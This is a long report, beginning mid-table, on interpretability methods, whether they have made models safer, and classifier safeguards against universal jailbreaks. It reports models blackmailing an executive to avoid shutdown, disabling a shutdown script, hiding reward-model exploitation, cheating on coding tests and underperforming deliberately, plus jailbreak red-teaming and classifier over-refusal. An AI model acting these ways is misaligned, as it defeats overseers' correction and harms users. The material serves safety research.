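| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, but two that occur together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would make a mistake in 1% of inputs. Superposition therefore leads to fewer mistakes when features are rare, and most of the things a text might be about are rare.

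Elhage and colleagues checked the superposition hypothesis against what researchers had already seen in larger networks. Their toy networks produced both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning, and real networks often contain both in the same layer. This match is fairly weak confirmation, since something else could also cause polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure that the geometry would. Tom Henighan of Anthropic's team wrote in 2024 that the hypothesis might well be false. He compared it to the caloric theory of heat, which was wrong but still led Sadi Carnot to results about engines that physicists use today.

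### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In the version that Anthropic described in April 2024, an activation x goes through two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f contains the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

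loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations, where dᵢ is the column of W_d that feature i contributes. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

The penalty distorts the answer slightly. For a single feature with true strength a, estimated strength f and a column of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. If λ is 2, a feature with a true strength of 5 gets an estimate of 4, and any feature weaker than 1 gets an estimate of 0.

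Anthropic published results for a small four-layer language model and a dictionary of 131,072 features. The last column gives the share of its predictive performance that the model keeps when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one.

| λ | Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

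A person can read through nine features fairly quickly, but at that setting a quarter of the activation remains unexplained.

Anthropic first applied the method to a one-layer model in October 2023. By May 2024 it had extracted tens of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger. Much of the work in between was engineering. The team had to shuffle the activations so that the autoencoder would not learn patterns in their order. By 2023 it had 100 terabytes of them, and shuffling took days because every job read all the data. The engineers fixed this by splitting the data into smaller and smaller piles until each fit in one machine's memory, extending a technique they found in a blog post.

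Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but a feature can look meaningful to a person even if the model doesn't use it. To test for this, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set features of the small four-layer model to zero or doubled them, then measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The predictions worsened more than chance would explain, although Anthropic called the result preliminary.

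Researchers have no agreed measure of how good a dictionary is. Anthropic used the training loss as a stand-in and warned that it might stop tracking usefulness at a large enough scale. When applied to large dictionaries, the 2023 method often produced many features that never activated and many that were nearly identical. The revised method reduced the share of features that never activated to less than 1%. A larger dictionary can also split one feature, such as "legal text", into several narrower ones. The figure of "tens of millions of features" therefore partly reflects the dictionary size Anthropic chose and is not a count of concepts discovered.

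### Tracing an answer

A dictionary gives the parts of a computation but not how they connect. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using tools their team introduced in a companion paper. They replaced the model's neurons, which are hard to interpret, with 30 million trained features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and added "error nodes" to correct for the replacement's errors. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later ones and mapped the results in an attribution graph. Researchers prune the graph's weak connections and group similar features by hand.

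In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activating features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features for saying "Austin". The model also used a parallel shortcut that did not depend on working out the state.

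Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Some tests were less informative because the procedure guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the graph, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's answer.

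They also found signs of planning. When asked to rhyme with "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with that word. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or the dictionary missed some of the planned words.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even there the method captured only a small part of what the model did. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain them. Reading a graph is also slow, and according to *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, manual analysis remains the bottleneck. That project automatically grouped features in two circuits about capitals. In its simplified graphs, by one measure,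 an average of 53% of the influence from prompt to answer ran through features, and the rest ran through error nodes.

### Reading words the model has not said

The most recent major result did not require a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and 14 colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in the last layer changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier layer. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts to get one table, J, for each layer:

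J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation at the earlier layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. W_U is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one sentence and leaves the activation's general tendency to produce a word.

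Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider direction in the activations with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, choosing the substitutes at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

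Swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. This counts against the objection that the spider direction might simply contain some of the answer "8". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens likewise ranked 21 highest, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the part of a representation that the lens picks out affects the answer more than the rest. They built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into the part that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the lens part fixed.

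Other tasks hardly depended on the lens directions. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide band of layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but barely changed scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions.

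Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, where information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

One of their two experiments on misconduct gave Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Removing the corresponding directions cut the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test from 71% to 3%. Attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

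The other experiment tested the prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when asked to pause during a task. They then put it in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and asked it for a progress report, without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for ethical and reflective words raised the score to 0.22. On a separate test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

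Much of the model remains unexplained. The lens directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. The lens can show only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether this is because of the model or a fault in the lens. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the lens directions.

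The results have had some outside scrutiny. Anthropic invited commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither replicates the success rates on Claude, and outsiders could not attempt to do so without access to its activations.

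### Ideas, engineers and scale

The superposition paper depended mostly on an idea and, according to Anthropic, required relatively little engineering. Sparse autoencoders needed both an idea and money. The team was unsure whether the approach would work, so it began with small experiments and invested in larger ones as the results improved. Money then let the team apply the method to a commercial model. The computing cost grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples the cost. Anthropic found that the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better explanation. With 30 million features, attribution graphs still gave insight on only a quarter of prompts.

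The Jacobian lens requires little computation: reading an activation takes little more than one multiplication by a stored table, J. An older method, the logit lens, requires even less because it leaves out J and applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers. They also cite Li and colleagues, who had already used the logit lens to read the hidden step in two-step questions and redirect the answer. Other researchers would therefore probably have reached the central finding before long. The experiments on blackmail and training are harder to imagine without Anthropic, because they required access to Claude's internals and enough staff to run dozens of tests.

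Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions". A funder in such a field can't know which idea will deserve a large budget, but can pay for more people to try different ideas on small models and then scale up what works. Critics dispute how much any of these methods has helped in practice, and scaling up one method would not settle that dispute. In 2024 one company held about a third of the field's positions, so funding researchers elsewhere might have led to a wider variety of approaches than spending the same sum on larger dictionaries.

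## Mechanistic interpretability: whether the tools have made models safer

An interpretability tool makes a model safer only if someone uses it to find or fix a fault that a cheaper method would have missed. Before 2025 few researchers had checked whether this happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and calls this "largely untested". A lot of work depends on this assumption, since interpretability of all kinds made up 35% of AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026).

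### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of features. The team had put much of its effort into the method. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so the team chose a task that is useful outside interpretability research, detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations.

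The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each number in an activation x a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Researchers adjust w and b until harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. The rival probe used the same kind of formula, but with only k features from the dictionary in place of the thousands of numbers in x. The team expected this restriction to improve results on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with a few meaningful features is less likely than one with thousands of weights to rely on accidental differences between the two sets of prompts, such as punctuation.

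They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Other requests looked harmful but were innocent, because the user only wanted a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

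The researchers measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe reached 1.0 in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single dictionary feature properly separated even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted it would do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

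Autoencoders lose information, which was part of the trouble. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, its score dropped by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The dictionary did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the comparison. This helped the linear probe too, so the published gap probably makes the probe look slightly better than it would have without the dictionary. However, other researchers found similar faults in their data without an autoencoder, by reading the passages that a linear probe scored highest.

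### The same question on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard classifiers on each task, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on fresh data. They then added autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options and measured how much the scores on the fresh data improved.

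Having an extra probe to choose from can lower the final score. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on both the validation set and fresh data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.92 on the validation set and 0.87 on fresh data. A practitioner who chooses by validation score switches to the autoencoder probe and loses 0.03 on fresh data. Something like this seems to have happened when training data were plentiful and balanced. The practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

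The researchers had expected the features to be useful under harder conditions, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples and sets in which only 5% of the examples were positive. The practitioner now chose autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks, but there was still no average gain. The researchers also tested two other conditions, one with wrong training labels and one with test data of a different kind. The validation set was no longer reliable for choosing a probe in these conditions, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with a linear one and again found no overall advantage for the autoencoder probe.

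Kantamneni and colleagues published the study at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both. But it covered far more tasks, and its main results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

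Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought probing was the wrong test. In an online exchange with Nanda, he argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe, and that there had never been much reason to expect it to. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect the labelled examples a probe needs. For instance, a model might give the answer it represents as true, or the answer it predicts the user believes. If the users in the training data are always right, no example distinguishes these two behaviours.

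Marks and his colleagues used features to remove a classifier's unwanted reliance on a person's gender, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because a developer willing to spend heavily on interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better examples.

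### Searching for hidden behaviour

Marks's own auditing game is closer to the job safety researchers want done. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

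This does not show that the teams needed the interpretability tools. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game, and that the training data now seemed to him easier to understand without interpretability than he had first thought. Four teams are also too few to separate the tools' contribution from their users' skill, and the game can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

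Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They took Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 behaviours in it, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then applied either weaker or stronger training against confessing. These combinations produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool was tested in 896 runs.

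| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

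Nearly all the improvement came from the many varied prompts that the helper model wrote for each technique. Autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent then investigated it.

The tools that read activations did help on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. In one case, chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16, and adding an autoencoder raised that to eight. But two of the techniques that used a helper model exposed it in 15.

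AuditBench so far gives no support to a common defence of interpretability, that it will matter more as models get better at hiding things. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. On AuditBench's models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools that read activations did three to four points worse than chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, a margin that could easily be due to chance in 224 runs.

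The failure may reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never guessed that the model was cheating. A stronger investigator might have done better with the same evidence. But narrow training of this kind seems to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so a fault that arose naturally could be harder to find.

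Two other results are more favourable to tools that examine a model's internals. *Pando* (2026) tested how well various methods predict a model's decisions, for example about buying a car, when the model gives no explanation or a false one. Calculating how strongly each part of the input affects the decision improved predictions by an average of 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points over a baseline that used only examples of the model's behaviour. This method requires access to the model's internals but no dictionary. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing all stayed within about one point of the baseline. In an auditing game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

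### An audit before release

The strongest practical case is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them.

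Anthropic's interpretability researchers, led by Jack Lindsey, responded with a steering vector. They took two contrasting prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction v that roughly stands for "this is a test". They then removed some of it while the model worked:

h′ = h − αv

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. With its suspicion partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The ordinary tests had stopped measuring alignment, and work on the model's internals made them informative again.

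Some of the misconduct in the 8% figure may have been a side effect of the steering. The result also depends on which vector the researchers chose, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Despite the money spent on them, dictionary features did no better than a vector made from a single pair of prompts.

Anthropic released the model in September 2025. Google DeepMind credits the researchers with repairing the evaluation. The repair is useful, but it makes users safer only if a bad result would lead the company to retrain or withhold the model.

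If researchers search a dictionary for signs of deception and find none, that result would be even harder to act on, because the model may still be computing something that the dictionary lacks. Barez and colleagues point out that a dictionary is a stand-in for the model, and that two networks can give the same answers by different calculations. Many current models also use a newer design that sends each activation to a few "experts", smaller networks that can number 256 or more in a layer. Changing an activation to see what it does can also change which experts handle it later, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the effect.

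### Whether to spend less

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay on the website AI Frontiers, calls the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and argues that the field should receive less money. It reviews a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months in 2023 finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

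They also give a reason to expect similar results in future. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. Compressing the weights into a paragraph must leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against hoping to explain an entire model, but a weaker one against looking for a particular fault, since each of the behaviours planted in AuditBench can be described in a sentence.

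The track record also depends on which methods count as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues include steering in their survey but treat saliency maps as a separate family, which would remove one of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list. Hendrycks and Hiscott class steering with representation engineering, the alternative they recommend. That approach, which Hendrycks helped to develop, looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Under their classification, the Sonnet 4.5 audit would count as a success for representation engineering.

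Amodei wrote his essay a month before theirs and wanted more spending. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but feared that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He conceded that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value.

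The 2027 target looks unlikely if it depends on dictionaries. Amodei said that over 30 million features had been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. A dictionary of a billion features would be about 33 times as large. If training also had to run 33 times as long, it would take about 1,100 times as much computing power. The probing results don't suggest that the larger dictionary would detect faults any better, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made relatively little difference to their probes. Other tools may get closer to the target, but the best tool in AuditBench, which did not use the model's internals, still missed 42% of the time.

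### DeepMind's change of course

At the time of the March 2025 report, DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from research on autoencoders, though it still thought them useful for exploring data and investigating puzzling behaviour. The team was not giving up on interpretability, although the newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay implied that it was. The larger change came in December, when Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had given up the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would choose problems by their likely benefit to safety.

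The team acknowledged that it had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what the improvement would let anyone do. Each project now needs a task on which failure would be obvious, such as extracting a goal that someone has hidden in a model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, and exploratory work should show some promise within about two weeks.

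One of their examples involves no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, it complied every time.

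Critics of the change say that basic science produces useful results slowly and in ways nobody can plan. One asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another, in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that once researchers must beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever does so, whether or not it explains anything.

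The Sonnet 4.5 audit partly supports the critics. Lindsey's team began it without a benchmark in mind. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use, and it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very useful along the way. However, his team has early access to new frontier models, where there is plenty left to discover. DeepMind's researchers think people without such access need stricter rules.

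Much of the disagreement is about how soon research needs to be useful. Google DeepMind wants work that produces useful results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five. Someone who expects it in 2050 can reasonably support a research programme that produces nothing useful before 2040. The team claims that one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem, but it does not ask anyone to stop ambitious work. This claim about marginal return could be true even if the ambitious programme eventually succeeds.

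Nanda takes a middle position. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, he thinks that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. That would be more than enough to diagnose errors that don't involve deception, but deception might occur in the part of the model that nobody could read.

### What the money bought

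Linear probes are the clearest practical success in these tests, but recent spending contributed little to it. Barez and colleagues report that research on probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, before Anthropic existed and before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on a commercial language model. While trying to outperform probes, later researchers discovered how well this simple tool works against disguised requests.

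The negative results may have been a better investment than most of the positive ones. They took only a few people's time to produce. If they led a fifth of a field that cost $25 million to $50 million a year to switch to more useful work, they redirected $5 million to $10 million of research spending a year. The same comparison would have saved more in 2023, when autoencoders were new and linear probes were already standard.

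Spending on interpretability also trained people. DeepMind's researchers say that interpretability researchers were the right people to steer Sonnet 4.5 because they knew how to work with a model's internals, even though the steering was not really mechanistic interpretability. A company could perhaps have trained such people more cheaply by giving them practical problems from the start. In 2021, though, it would have been hard to know which problems to choose, because models did not yet recognise that they were being tested.

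On this evidence, the average return is positive but small for the sums involved. Further spending on larger dictionaries would probably do very little for safety, and testing the tools against simple alternatives looks like a much better use of the money. The models, agent and training data behind AuditBench are public, so a university group could now test whether a new method exposes hidden behaviour that ordinary questioning misses, without access to any company's model.

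## Safeguards against misuse

Researchers can measure progress on safeguards more directly than progress on interpretability, by timing how long an expert takes to get dangerous help from a protected model. The most serious attack is a universal jailbreak, a single way around a model's refusals that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, and a novice couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works only occasionally is of limited use. Companies therefore pay red teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, to look for universal jailbreaks.

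### How a classifier screens a conversation

A classifier is a second model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its version from a written list of rules, called a constitution. Some rules cover forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and others cover permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

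One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the model's answer as it appears and, after each token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Lowering a filter's threshold for blocking stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent conversations. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 420 innocent conversations for every dangerous one it stopped.

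### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways. For the first, an early prototype, Anthropic invited 405 red teamers to attack it. About 183 were active, and Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

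The second system was practical, but its tests were automated. They used jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built partly from techniques that the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' training. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5% (4.4% according to *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*). They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in the sample of 5,000) and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

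From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight questions. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the aim was again to find a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by that aim because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still expose a gap. In the earlier test, nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions by the lenient standard.

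Sharma and colleagues defend the target by arguing that dangerous projects have many steps. Under a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, their most successful red teamer got answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step project, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker could find some of the missing answers elsewhere, so the true protection is probably weaker.

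### A cheaper successor

Red teamers eventually found universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four in a later system of the same design, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, then looked for ways to reduce the computing power it needed.

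Their final system starts with a linear probe, the simple tool that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test. The probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

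In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
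| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to verify. If the first system in the table raised the cost of running a model by about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the last one raises it by less than 1%.

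The improvement in security is less certain because the measurement is based on so few discoveries. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the first system's rate of 19 per million. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system during roughly 1,736 hours of attacks. But the paid red teamers had not found a fully detailed one in the previous version either, while experts outside the bounty programme found one with automated tools and considerable effort.

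Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Hours of expert effort

Anthropic designed and graded all these tests itself. Outside evidence comes from AISI, the British government body behind the Alignment Project. AISI also tests several companies' models by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

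AISI doesn't name the two systems, and two systems can't establish how fast the whole industry improved. Differences between companies at any one time are also large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team at AISI took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. The subject of the request mattered even more. Jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

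AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were not much harder to attack. General ability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in resistance, an absolute correlation of about 0.31, which is below the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treated as low. Unlike many safety benchmarks, this measure doesn't improve just because models get larger.

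The closest comparable figure for 2026 is for hacking. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test, but it doesn't mean progress has stopped. Hacking is probably harder to guard against than biological weapons, because security staff need much of the same knowledge for legitimate work.

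Automation is a bigger problem for measuring attacks in expert hours. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, testers will have to count computing power as well as expert hours to measure the resources an attack requires.

OpenAI already publishes some figures of this kind. Its *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. For the next flagship model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives about 200,000 GPU-hours, but this covers only one part of the search. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it then worked to block. Four private red-teaming organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI thinks some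 universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, so some of the improvement may have come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Why the spending worked

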